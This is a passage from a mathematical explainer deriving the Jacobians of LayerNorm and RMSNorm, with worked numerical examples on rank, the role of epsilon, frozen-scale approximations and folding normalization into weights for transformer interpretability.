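# The Jacobian of LayerNorm and RMSNorm: projection, rescaling and their consequences for interpretability

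## What normalization layers compute and what a Jacobian measures

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) and root mean square normalization (RMSNorm) are operations in transformers, the neural network architecture behind nearly all current language models. Each divides a vector of numbers by a measure of its size, so that the next computation receives inputs of a standard magnitude. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry. A large model repeats the operation dozens of times for every token (a word or part of a word).

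The Jacobian of such a layer is the matrix of its partial derivatives, which measure how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Training depends on the Jacobian because error signals pass backwards through every normalization layer. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a trained network's weights and internal vectors how it arrives at its outputs, also depends on it. If a researcher changes something early in the network, the Jacobian determines how much of that change passes through the next normalization layer, and in what direction.

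### The residual stream

A transformer language model holds one vector of fixed length $d$ for each token and updates it layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector looked up in a learned table. Each layer has two branches. The attention branch moves information between tokens by adding to each token's vector a weighted sum of vectors computed from that token and earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) branch handles one token at a time, multiplying its vector by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function to the result and multiplying by a second matrix.

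In the design that Elhage and colleagues analyse, each branch adds its output to the stream, so the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus all branch outputs up to that point. An unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into logits, one score for each entry in the vocabulary. The model assigns a higher next-token probability to entries with higher logits.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 36 layers and a residual stream of 2,880 coordinates. It applies RMSNorm before each attention branch and before each mixture-of-experts block, which is an MLP split into 128 alternatives, four of which run for any given token. Each token therefore goes through 72 normalizations inside the layers and one more just before the unembedding, for a total of 73.

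### The two formulas

For a vector $x$ with coordinates $x_1,\dots,x_d$, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 .$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The denominator is the scale. The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ are learned vectors shared by all tokens. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when all the coordinates are equal. According to PyTorch's *LayerNorm* documentation, the gain starts at one, the bias starts at zero, and $\varepsilon$ defaults to $10^{-5}$.

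RMSNorm leaves out the mean:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2+\varepsilon}} .$$

PyTorch's *RMSNorm* has a gain and no bias.

Let $d=4$ and $x=(11,5,3,-3)$, with gain 1, bias 0 and $\varepsilon$ small enough to ignore. The mean is 4. Subtracting it leaves $(7,1,-1,-7)$, whose squares average 25, so the scale is 5 and LayerNorm returns $(1.4,\,0.2,\,-0.2,\,-1.4)$. RMSNorm divides the original vector by its root mean square, about 6.4, and returns roughly $(1.72,\,0.78,\,0.47,\,-0.47)$. Doubling $x$ changes neither output. Adding 10 to every coordinate changes only the RMSNorm output.

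LayerNorm computes each token's mean and scale from that token's $d$ coordinates alone. This is its main difference from the earlier batch normalization, which standardizes each coordinate with averages over many training examples. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) wanted a method that worked with a batch of one, did the same thing in training and in use, and suited recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence. The internal signal in a recurrent network tends to grow or shrink at each step, and the gradients explode or vanish with it. LayerNorm interrupts that process because its output doesn't depend on the overall size of its input. They found that it stabilized the internal dynamics and shortened training substantially.

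Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, conjectured that LayerNorm's benefit came from the division and that models could do without the centring. They trained a recurrent English–German translation model with each layer. Both layers roughly halved the number of steps to convergence, and the translation scores differed by at most 0.2 points on two test sets. A thousand steps took 665 seconds with LayerNorm and 501 with RMSNorm. Across all the models they tried, RMSNorm reduced running time by 7% to 64%. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek as RMSNorm families, along with most other open-weight language models released after 2023. Interpretability researchers still study older models that use LayerNorm, including GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia.

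### A hyperplane and a sphere

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) splits LayerNorm, without its gain and bias, into two steps. The first subtracts the mean, which is a linear map that multiplies the vector by $P=I-\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/d$ and so projects it orthogonally onto the hyperplane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. The second divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives the result length $\sqrt d$ because $\lVert Px\rVert=\sqrt d\,\sigma$. (The LayerNorm output in the example above has length $\sqrt 4=2$.) RMSNorm skips the projection and only rescales the vector to length $\sqrt d$.

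*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) shows that $\varepsilon$ leaves the outputs just inside the sphere, the gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and the bias shifts the ellipsoid. With PyTorch's default $\varepsilon$, the shortfall in length is negligible unless the input's standard deviation falls to about 0.003.

LayerNorm discards each token's mean and length, while RMSNorm discards only the length. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) point out in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* that no choice of gain and bias can restore the discarded values, because these values vary from token to token while the gain and bias stay fixed. In the models they measured, the residual stream grew longer with depth and its length varied widely between tokens. Normalization cut the standard deviation of that length by a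 factor of 10 to 100.

The mean seems to matter much less. For an expanded version of the paper, Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the residual stream and the all-ones vector before normalization. In every model except GPT-2 XL, the angle averaged about 90 degrees with a small spread, so centring removed almost nothing. Chance would produce roughly the same angle, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions usually lies within a degree or two of perpendicular to any fixed one. The result therefore shows only that these models make no special use of the all-ones direction, not that they avoid it. It does mean that LayerNorm and RMSNorm act on the stream in nearly the same way in most of these models.

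The projection may matter more in very small models. Brody and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with $d=8$ to name the most frequent token in a sequence, and training took three times as many steps without the projection. They expect this advantage to fade as $d$ grows.

### Pre-norm and post-norm

Write $N$ for either kind of normalization and $F_l$ for the $l$-th branch, attention or MLP. There are two standard places to put $N$:

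$$\text{post-norm:}\quad x_{l+1}=N\big(x_l+F_l(x_l)\big)$$

$$\text{pre-norm:}\quad x_{l+1}=x_l+F_l\big(N(x_l)\big)$$

The original transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) was post-norm, meaning it normalized the stream after every addition. A pre-norm model normalizes only the copy of the stream that enters each branch. Its stream can therefore grow, and *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) notes that the model needs one extra normalization at the top. The logits are then $W_U N(x_L)$, where $x_L$ is the final stream vector.

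Pre-norm has become the usual choice because it is easier to train. Xiong, Yang and colleagues reported this in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports it too. *GPAS* (2025) describes a hybrid, Sandwich-LN, which normalizes both before and after each branch. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka cites OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 as recent models that depart from plain pre-norm.

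### What a Jacobian measures

Consider a function that takes two numbers and returns two, $f(a,b)=(ab,\;a+b^2)$. At $a=3$, $b=2$ it returns $(6,7)$. Its Jacobian has one row for each output and one column for each input:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix} b & a\\ 1 & 2b\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3\\ 1 & 4\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{at }(3,2).$$

The 3 in the top row means that a small increase in $b$ raises the first output three times as fast.

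There are two ways to use this matrix. The first works forward, multiplying $J$ by a small input change to predict the output change. If $a$ rises by 0.1 and $b$ falls by 0.1, the predicted change is $J\,(0.1,-0.1)^\top=(-0.1,\,-0.3)^\top$. The outputs actually go from $(6,7)$ to $(5.89,\,6.71)$, a change of $(-0.11,\,-0.29)$, so the prediction is off by 0.01 in each place. With an input change a tenth as large, the error is a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001. The Jacobian gives this first-order response, which is accurate for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones.

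The second use of the Jacobian is to pull a gradient back from the outputs to the inputs. Suppose a later computation produces a score equal to five times the first output minus the second. The gradient of the score with respect to the outputs is $g=(5,-1)^\top$. Multiplying by the transpose gives the gradient with respect to the inputs, $J^\top g=(9,\,11)^\top$. Near this point, the score therefore rises by 9 for each unit of $a$ and by 11 for each unit of $b$. The two uses must predict the same change in score. For the input change $(0.1,-0.1)$, the pulled-back gradient gives $0.9-1.1=-0.2$, and the forward prediction gives $5(-0.1)-(-0.3)=-0.2$.

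Pushing a perturbation forward through the Jacobian shows its effect on every output. Pulling back starts from one output quantity, such as the training loss or the logit of a particular word, and shows its sensitivity to every input at once. Training uses pulling back, called backpropagation, as do gradient-based attribution methods in interpretability. The Jacobian of a chain of operations is the product of the Jacobians of its parts.

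A normalization layer maps $d$ numbers to $d$ numbers, so its Jacobian is a $d\times d$ matrix that depends on the input vector. In gpt-oss-120b, this matrix has about 8.3 million entries per token at each normalization, but software can compute products with it without constructing the full matrix. Since the layer handles each token separately, the Jacobian for a whole text is block diagonal, with one block per token. A change to one token's vector can affect another token only through an attention branch.

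### Why interpretability researchers care about this derivative

Without the last normalization, the logits of a pre-norm transformer would be $W_U x_L$. Since $x_L$ is a sum of branch outputs, each logit would be a sum of contributions from the branches, and a researcher could calculate each contribution exactly. The normalization prevents this because its scale factor depends on all the branch outputs together.

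The four-coordinate example shows how large the disturbance can be. Suppose an attention branch had added 1 more to the first coordinate, turning $(11,5,3,-3)$ into $(12,5,3,-3)$. If the scale had stayed at 5, the LayerNorm output would have changed by $(0.15,\,-0.05,\,-0.05,\,-0.05)$. The actual change is about $(0.047,\,-0.060,\,-0.033,\,+0.046)$. The first coordinate moves less than a third as far as it would have at fixed scale, and the last moves in the opposite direction. This happens because the addition lengthens the centred vector and raises the scale from 5 to about 5.36, which makes every output coordinate smaller in magnitude than it would have been at scale 5, including the three that the branch did not change.

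To first order, a small change $\delta$ to the final stream vector changes the logits by $W_U J_N(x_L)\,\delta$, where $J_N$ is the Jacobian of the normalization. The same Jacobian, evaluated at the stream vector entering each later branch, describes how a small change made by an earlier component affects that branch's normalized input.

The same dependence affects training. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* that the derivatives of the mean and variance, which re-centre and rescale the backpropagated gradients, are important to LayerNorm's success. RMSNorm trains about as well with no mean to differentiate, so the derivative of the scale is probably the one that matters.

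Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their main analysis and dealt with it in an appendix. They observe that everything in LayerNorm except the division is a fixed affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), which can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The division multiplies the whole vector by a single number, so they treat it as a variable reweighting of whatever passes through the layer. They acknowledge that this makes contributions passing through different sets of layers hard to compare. In addition, a researcher can describe the model's computation on a given input exactly by using the scale from that input, but can't use that scale to predict the effect of altering or deleting a component, because the altered vector would have a different scale.

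## Deriving the Jacobian of LayerNorm and RMSNorm

The Jacobians of LayerNorm and RMSNorm have the same form. Each projects out certain directions of the input change (one for RMSNorm, two for LayerNorm), divides what is left by the scale and multiplies each coordinate by its gain. We derive RMSNorm's Jacobian first because it is shorter, then get LayerNorm's from it in one more step. Throughout, we use the example input $x=(3,1,-1,1)$ and the change $\delta=(1,0,0,0)$. We set the constant $\varepsilon$ to zero at first and restore it later.

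### RMSNorm

Let $r=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i x_i^2}$ be the root mean square, so that the $i$-th output is $y_i=\gamma_i x_i/r$. An increase in one coordinate $x_j$ changes the numerator of $y_j$ only, but it also changes $r$, which divides every coordinate. The derivative of $r$ is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_j}=\frac{1}{2r}\cdot\frac{2x_j}{d}=\frac{x_j}{d\,r}.$$

The quotient rule then gives, with $I_{ij}$ equal to 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise,

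$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=\gamma_i\,\frac{I_{ij}\,r-x_i\,\dfrac{x_j}{d\,r}}{r^2}=\frac{\gamma_i}{r}\left(I_{ij}-\frac{x_ix_j}{d\,r^2}\right).$$

Since $d\,r^2=\lVert x\rVert^2$, the last fraction is $u_iu_j$, where $u=x/\lVert x\rVert$ is the unit vector along the input. In matrix form,

$$J_{\mathrm{RMS}}=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac1r\,\big(I-uu^\top\big).$$

Applied to a change $\delta$, this matrix first subtracts $u(u^\top\delta)$, the part of $\delta$ along $u$. This leaves the part perpendicular to $x$ unchanged, which the layer then divides by $r$ and multiplies by the gain. Lei (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block*, calls RMSNorm a "radial filter" for this reason.

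In the example, $r=\sqrt3\approx1.73$ and $u^\top\delta\approx0.87$. The radial part of $\delta$ is $(0.75,\,0.25,\,-0.25,\,0.25)$, which accounts for three quarters of its squared length. The remainder is $(0.25,\,-0.25,\,0.25,\,-0.25)$, and dividing it by $r$ gives a predicted output change of $(0.144,\,-0.144,\,0.144,\,-0.144)$.

Even without the derivation, we can see that the derivative of RMSNorm along $x$ is zero, because multiplying $x$ by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. The derivation also shows that $x$ is the only direction removed, and that every direction orthogonal to $x$ is scaled by $1/r$ before the gain is applied.

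### LayerNorm

LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied to the centred vector $Px$, plus a bias. The root mean square of $Px$ is the standard deviation $\sigma$, and the Jacobian of the centring step is $P$ itself, because centring is linear. By the chain rule, with $u$ now standing for the unit centred vector $Px/\lVert Px\rVert$,

$$J_{\mathrm{LN}}=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac1\sigma\,(I-uu^\top)\,P=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac1\sigma\,\big(P-uu^\top\big).$$

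The second equality holds because the coordinates of $u$ already sum to zero, so centring leaves $u$ unchanged and $u^\top P=u^\top$. The bias is constant, so its derivative is zero.

Both forms appear in the literature. Xiong and colleagues derived the product form with the quotient rule, as a lemma for their analysis of training. Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, print the same product. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, differentiate the mean and the standard deviation separately and arrive at

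$$\frac1\sigma\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top-\tfrac1d\tilde z\tilde z^\top\Big),$$

where $\tilde z$ is the normalized vector before the gain and bias. This is the difference form again, since $\tilde z=\sqrt d\,u$.

This algebra was used for batch normalization before it was used for transformers. *A Theoretical Framework for Deep Locally Connected ReLU Network* (Tian, 2018) shows that backpropagation through a batch normalization layer projects each neuron's incoming gradient perpendicular to two vectors, the all-ones vector and the vector of that neuron's values across the training examples in the batch.

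In the running example the mean is 1, the centred vector is $(2,0,-2,0)$ and $\sigma=\sqrt2\approx1.41$. LayerNorm with unit gain and no bias returns $(1.414,\,0,\,-1.414,\,0)$. The change $\delta$ splits into three perpendicular parts:

| Part of $\delta$ | Vector | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ | 1/4 |
| Radial | $(\tfrac12,0,-\tfrac12,0)$ | 1/2 |
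| Remainder | $(\tfrac14,-\tfrac14,\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$ | 1/4 |

Only the remainder survives. Dividing it by $\sigma$ gives the full first-order response, $(0.177,\,-0.177,\,0.177,\,-0.177)$. (RMSNorm left the same remainder, but only because the mean and radial parts here happen to add up to a multiple of $x$. In general RMSNorm lets through one more direction than LayerNorm.)

Written out, the whole Jacobian at this point is

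$$J_{\mathrm{LN}}=\frac{1}{4\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&-1\\-1&3&-1&-1\\1&-1&1&-1\\-1&-1&-1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column of this matrix is the response just computed. Every row sums to zero, so adding the same amount to all four coordinates has no effect. The first and third columns are equal, so raising the first coordinate and lowering the third by the same small amount has no first-order effect either, since this only lengthens the centred vector $(2,0,-2,0)$.

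### Rank and singular values

Write $Q=P-uu^\top$ for the bracket in the LayerNorm Jacobian. It is symmetric, because $P$ and $uu^\top$ both are. Its square is

$$Q^2=P^2-Puu^\top-uu^\top P+u(u^\top u)u^\top=P-uu^\top-uu^\top+uu^\top=Q,$$

using $P^2=P$, $Pu=u$ and $u^\top u=1$. A symmetric matrix that equals its own square is an orthogonal projection, and its eigenvalues are all 0 or 1. The trace therefore counts the ones. The trace of $P$ is $d-1$ and the trace of $uu^\top$ is 1, so $Q$ has rank $d-2$. The two directions it sends to zero are $\mathbf 1$ and $u$.

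The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular input directions. At unit gain, LayerNorm's Jacobian has the singular value $1/\sigma$ repeated $d-2$ times and zero twice, while RMSNorm's has $1/r$ repeated $d-1$ times and zero once. *ReZero is All You Need* (2020) derives LayerNorm's two zero singular values without computing the matrix, by observing that shifting an input's mean or rescaling its variance doesn't change the output. Over a text of $n$ tokens, the Jacobian of each LayerNorm therefore has $2n$ zero singular values.

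With only two zeros among several thousand singular values, the layer removes a negligible part of a change in a random direction. The equal size of the other singular values has a more visible effect. At unit gain, the layer preserves the angles between changes orthogonal to the two null directions and multiplies their lengths by a common factor that depends on the token. If one token's centred vector is ten times as long as another's, a change orthogonal to the null directions of both tokens has a tenth of the effect on the output for the token with the longer vector.

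Xiong and colleagues then replace $\lVert Px\rVert$ with $\lVert x\rVert$ in their estimate of the Jacobian's largest singular value, which makes the estimate of order $\sqrt d/\lVert x\rVert$. This is accurate only when the mean of $x$ is small. Centring never lengthens a vector, so $\sqrt d/\lVert x\rVert$ is never larger than the true value and can be much smaller. In the running example it is 0.577, while the true value is 0.707. The replacement is reasonable for the zero-mean random inputs in their theory. It is also nearly right in most of the trained models that Gupta and colleagues measured, where the residual stream was nearly perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$.

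### The effect of an uneven gain

The gains in a trained model are rarely all equal. With uneven gains the Jacobian is $\tfrac1\sigma DQ$, where $D=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$, and it is no longer symmetric or a multiple of a projection. If no gain is zero, it still has rank $d-2$ and still maps the input directions $\mathbf 1$ and $u$ to zero, because $Q$ removes them before $D$ acts.

The other singular values spread out. They lie between the smallest and the largest absolute gain, each divided by $\sigma$. Trochelmann and colleagues prove the upper half of this statement:

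$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{LN}}\rVert_2\le\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\sigma}.$$

Let the gain in the example be $(2,1,1,1)$. The two non-zero singular values, both 0.707 at unit gain, become 0.935 and 0.707, well below the bound of 1.414. To reach the bound, a change would have to lie entirely along the coordinate with the largest gain, but the projection always removes the mean and radial parts of such a change first. A unit change along coordinate $k$ keeps a share $1-\tfrac1d-u_k^2$ of its squared length. With four coordinates this share is small, here one quarter. With thousands of coordinates it is close to one unless coordinate $k$ dominates the centred vector, so the bound is usually nearly exact in a real model.

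An uneven gain also changes which directions are missing from the layer's output. At unit gain, the coordinates of the response always sum to zero, so the response has no component along $\mathbf 1$. With gain $\gamma$, the weighted sum $\sum_i \Delta y_i/\gamma_i$ is zero instead, so the response has no component along the vector of reciprocals $1/\gamma$. For example, with gain $(2,1,1,1)$ the response to $\delta$ is $(0.354,\,-0.177,\,0.177,\,-0.177)$. Its coordinates sum to $0.177$, but their sum weighted by $(\tfrac12,1,1,1)$ is zero.

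The missing direction $1/\gamma$ is the same for every token, so LayerNorm's outputs have zero variance along it across any collection of tokens. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) uses this to find the direction from the learned gain, without running the model. The second missing direction, $u/\gamma$, changes with each token's vector. RMSNorm has only a token-dependent missing direction, so its gain alone doesn't force the outputs to have zero variance along any direction.

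Pulling a gradient $g$ back through the layer reverses the order of the operations:

$$J_{\mathrm{LN}}^\top g=\frac1\sigma\,Q\,(\gamma\odot g).$$

The gain now comes first and the projection last. The gradient at the input therefore sums to zero and is perpendicular to the centred vector, whatever the gain. Sources differ in which of the two matrices they give. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) prints the RMSNorm Jacobian with $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ on the right, which is the transpose of the matrix derived above. The two matrices are equal at unit gain, which many analyses assume because the next weight matrix can absorb $\gamma$.

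### Restoring epsilon

Real implementations divide by $\sqrt{s+\varepsilon}$, where $s=\sigma^2$ is the variance. The derivative of this denominator with respect to $x$ is $(Px)^\top/(d\sqrt{s+\varepsilon})$, and the quotient rule gives

$$J_{\mathrm{LN}}=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{s+\varepsilon}}\,\big(P-a\,uu^\top\big),\qquad a=\frac{s}{s+\varepsilon}.$$

The only new feature inside the bracket is the factor $a$, which is slightly less than 1. The layer removes a fraction $a$ of the radial change and lets the rest through. At unit gain a radial change therefore comes out multiplied by

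$$\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{s+\varepsilon}}=\frac{\varepsilon}{(s+\varepsilon)^{3/2}}.$$

LayerNorm's Jacobian still maps the mean direction exactly to zero, because $\varepsilon$ does not affect centring. The formula for RMSNorm is the same, with $I$ in place of $P$ and the mean square $r^2$ in place of $s$. In a real model, therefore, LayerNorm's Jacobian strictly has rank $d-1$ and RMSNorm's has full rank.

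With PyTorch's default for LayerNorm, $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the multipliers at unit gain are:

| Standard deviation $\sigma$ | $a$ | Multiplier for surviving directions | Multiplier for the radial direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.414 (the example) | 0.999995 | 0.707 | 0.0000035 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 10.0 | 0.010 |
| 0.00316 ($s=\varepsilon$) | 0.5 | 224 | 112 |
| 0 | 0 | 316 | 316 |

At the example's scale, the radial response is 200,000 times weaker than the response in the other centred directions, so it can safely be treated as zero. When the variance falls to the size of $\varepsilon$, the radial response is no longer negligible and the projection approximation fails. At zero variance, the Jacobian centres a perturbation and multiplies it by $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, scaling every centred direction equally.

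That last row is also the worst case. In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) keep $\varepsilon$ in their derivation and bound the norm of the Jacobian by $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ at unit gain. An uneven gain multiplies the bound by $\max_i|\gamma_i|$. Without $\varepsilon$ the norm is unbounded, because $1/\sigma$ grows without limit as the coordinates approach one another.

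The factor $a$ also determines the length of the normalized vector, whose squared length is $a\,d$ instead of $d$. This is the shortfall from the sphere that Riechers described. Relative to $d$, the shortfall in squared length is $1-a$, which is also the fraction of a radial change that passes through the normalization.

*Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* adds $\varepsilon$ to the squared length $\lVert x\rVert^2$ instead of the mean square. This $\varepsilon$ equals $d$ times the one in PyTorch, which is why the paper's bound for RMSNorm contains an extra $\sqrt d$.

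### The frozen-scale Jacobian

Suppose a researcher runs the model on a text, records the scale at a normalization layer, and from then on treats it as a constant. The layer becomes linear apart from its bias, and its derivative is the frozen-scale Jacobian:

$$J_{\mathrm{LN}}^{\mathrm{frozen}}=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac1\sigma\,P,\qquad J_{\mathrm{RMS}}^{\mathrm{frozen}}=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac1r .$$

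In software this takes one instruction, which excludes the scale from differentiation but leaves the forward computation unchanged. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, calls the result detached rescaling. Its forward pass is the same as that of ordinary RMSNorm, and its Jacobian still includes the division by the scale but not the projection.

The frozen-scale and full Jacobians differ by a single term:

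$$J_{\mathrm{LN}}^{\mathrm{frozen}}-J_{\mathrm{LN}}=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\frac1\sigma\,uu^\top .$$

This matrix has rank one, so for any change $\delta$ the two predictions can differ only along $\gamma\odot u$, the direction of the layer's current output minus the bias. In the example, the frozen-scale response to $\delta$ is $(0.530,\,-0.177,\,-0.177,\,-0.177)$. Subtracting the full response leaves $(0.354,\,0,\,-0.354,\,0)$, which is exactly a quarter of the output $(1.414,\,0,\,-1.414,\,0)$.

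The quarter is the first-order growth of the scale $\sigma$, since the radial part of $\delta$, $(\tfrac12,0,-\tfrac12,0)$, is a quarter of the centred vector $(2,0,-2,0)$. The actual growth is 26%, from 1.414 to 1.785. The full Jacobian includes the resulting shrinkage of the output, which the frozen-scale Jacobian omits.

The effect of the omission depends on the direction of the change. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has on average about 0.02% of its squared length along $u$, so the two Jacobians give almost the same result. They differ most when the change is parallel to the centred vector. If $\delta = \epsilon x$ for a small positive $\epsilon$, the full Jacobian gives no change in the output, while the frozen-scale one gives an output that grows by a fraction $\epsilon$.

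This matters for interpretability because researchers usually study changes that are pieces of the residual stream, such as the output of one branch, rather than random changes. The pieces add up to the stream, so their components along $u$ add up to the full length of the centred vector, and on average each piece points somewhat along it. When a frozen-scale Jacobian acts on all the pieces, the results sum to the layer's output minus its bias, whereas the results from the full Jacobian sum to zero. Some gradient-based attribution methods freeze the scale to obtain the nonzero sum.

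### Where the linear approximation fails

Adding 1 to a coordinate of $(3,1,-1,1)$ is too large a change for even the full Jacobian to predict exactly. The new vector is $(4,1,-1,1)$, with mean 1.25 and standard deviation 1.785, and LayerNorm returns $(1.540,\,-0.140,\,-1.260,\,-0.140)$. The actual change compares with the predictions as follows:

| | Output change | Distance from the exact change |
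|---|---|---|
| Frozen scale | $(0.530,-0.177,-0.177,-0.177)$ | 0.525 |
| Full Jacobian | $(0.177,-0.177,0.177,-0.177)$ | 0.076 |
| Full Jacobian plus second-order term | $(0.110,-0.133,0.155,-0.133)$ | 0.019 |
| Exact | $(0.126,-0.140,0.154,-0.140)$ | |

The full Jacobian predicts the correct sign in every coordinate but overestimates the length of the change by about a quarter. The frozen-scale prediction has the wrong sign in the third coordinate.

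The accuracy of the full Jacobian's prediction depends on the size of the change relative to the vector it modifies. Adding $\delta$ to a vector ten times as long, $(30,10,-10,10)$, changes the output by $(0.0170,\,-0.0172,\,0.0175,\,-0.0172)$. The full Jacobian predicts a magnitude of 0.0177 in every coordinate, with the correct signs, so the error is now under 4% in each. The frozen-scale prediction doesn't improve in the same way, because it is wrong at first order. It gives $(0.053,\,-0.018,\,-0.018,\,-0.018)$, which is still about three times too large in the first coordinate and has the wrong sign in the third.

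The geometry gives an exact rule. Centre the change and divide it by the length of the centred vector. Let $c$ be the signed size of its radial part and $t$ the size of its tangential part, the part perpendicular to $u$. The new centred vector has relative length $1+c$ along the old direction and $t$ across it. With unit gain and $\varepsilon=0$, the output therefore turns through the angle

$$\theta=\arctan\!\left(\frac{t}{1+c}\right),$$

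as long as $c>-1$. The linear prediction is $t$, whatever the value of $c$.

Take a purely tangential change first, so that $c=0$. The output turns by $\arctan(t)$ along the sphere, while the Jacobian moves it a relative distance $t$ along a straight line that touches the sphere at the starting point. The table gives the gap between the predicted and actual outputs as a share of the predicted change:

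| Relative size $t$ | Linear prediction | Actual turn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 5.7° | 5% |
| 0.5 | 28.6° | 26.6° | 24% |
| 1 | 57.3° | 45.0° | 41% |
| 3 | 171.9° | 71.6° | 72% |

The output can't turn by more than 90 degrees, however large the tangential change, so the linear map increasingly overestimates the effect of larger changes. The predicted output points in exactly the right direction from the origin, but it is too long by a factor of $\sqrt{1+t^2}$.

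A purely radial change does not affect the output unless it reverses the vector, so the linear prediction of zero is exact. Radial changes cause errors when combined with tangential ones, because they change the scale that divides the tangential part. This causes most of the error in the running example, where $c=0.25$ and $t=0.177$. The tangential response shrinks from 0.177 to $0.177/1.25=0.141$, and the curvature of the sphere reduces it by only about another 0.001.

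Lei bounds the error of the linear prediction for RMSNorm in any number of dimensions. If the change is at most a fraction $\eta$ of the vector's length, the error is at most $3\eta^2/(1-\eta)^2$ of the output's length. This bound is 0.8% for a 5% change and 3.7% for a 10% change. It is loose, since the angle formula gives an error of about 0.6% for a 10% change in the worst direction, though that is still about 6% of the change.

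The second derivative collects these corrections. For the map from $z$ to the unit vector $u=z/\lVert z\rVert$, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleGPT*, give it as a function of two input changes $p$ and $q$:

$$-\frac{1}{\lVert z\rVert^2}\Big[(u^\top p)\,Tq+(u^\top q)\,Tp+(p^\top Tq)\,u\Big],\qquad T=I-uu^\top .$$

Setting both changes equal to $\delta$ and halving the result gives the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. In relative units it lowers the tangential response from $t$ to $t(1-c)$ and pulls the output back by $t^2/2$ along its old direction. LayerNorm uses the same formula with the centred vector as $z$ and the centred change as $\delta$, and multiplies the result by $\sqrt d$. In the running example this cuts the error by a factor of four. (The formula for the loss curvature in the main text of *SimpleGPT* omits the contribution of the last term in the bracket.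 The appendix includes it.)

Chen and colleagues used this derivative to study how sharply the loss curves during training. They prove that the curvature contributed by normalization shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ relative to the ordinary curvature of the loss. They assume unit gain, a weight matrix that spreads its effect over many directions, and no special alignment between the weights, the input and the loss derivatives. The last assumption is the most likely to fail for the changes that interpretability researchers make, since removing a large piece of the stream is a change aligned with the stream.

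Such a removal can also make the linear prediction too small. Suppose a deleted component supplied 90% of the centred vector's length, and removing it also causes a tangential change of 10% of that length, so $c=-0.9$ and $t=0.1$. The Jacobian predicts a turn of 5.7 degrees, but the output turns by 45 degrees, because the layer divides the remaining vector by a scale about a seventh of the original.

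## Folding the linear parts of normalization into the weights

Apart from the division, LayerNorm consists of two fixed linear steps (centring and multiplying by the gain) and a constant bias. Folding moves all three into the neighbouring weights without changing the model's outputs. The division has to stay because the divisor depends on the input.

### Folding into the next matrix

Suppose a weight matrix $W$ with bias $b$ follows the LayerNorm. Writing out the composition and collecting terms gives

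$$W\Big(\gamma\odot\frac{Px}{\sigma}+\beta\Big)+b=\frac{\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P\big)\,x}{\sigma}+\big(W\beta+b\big).$$

The folded matrix $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,P$ is $W$ with each column multiplied by its gain and then each row's mean subtracted from the entries in that row. The folded bias is $W\beta+b$.

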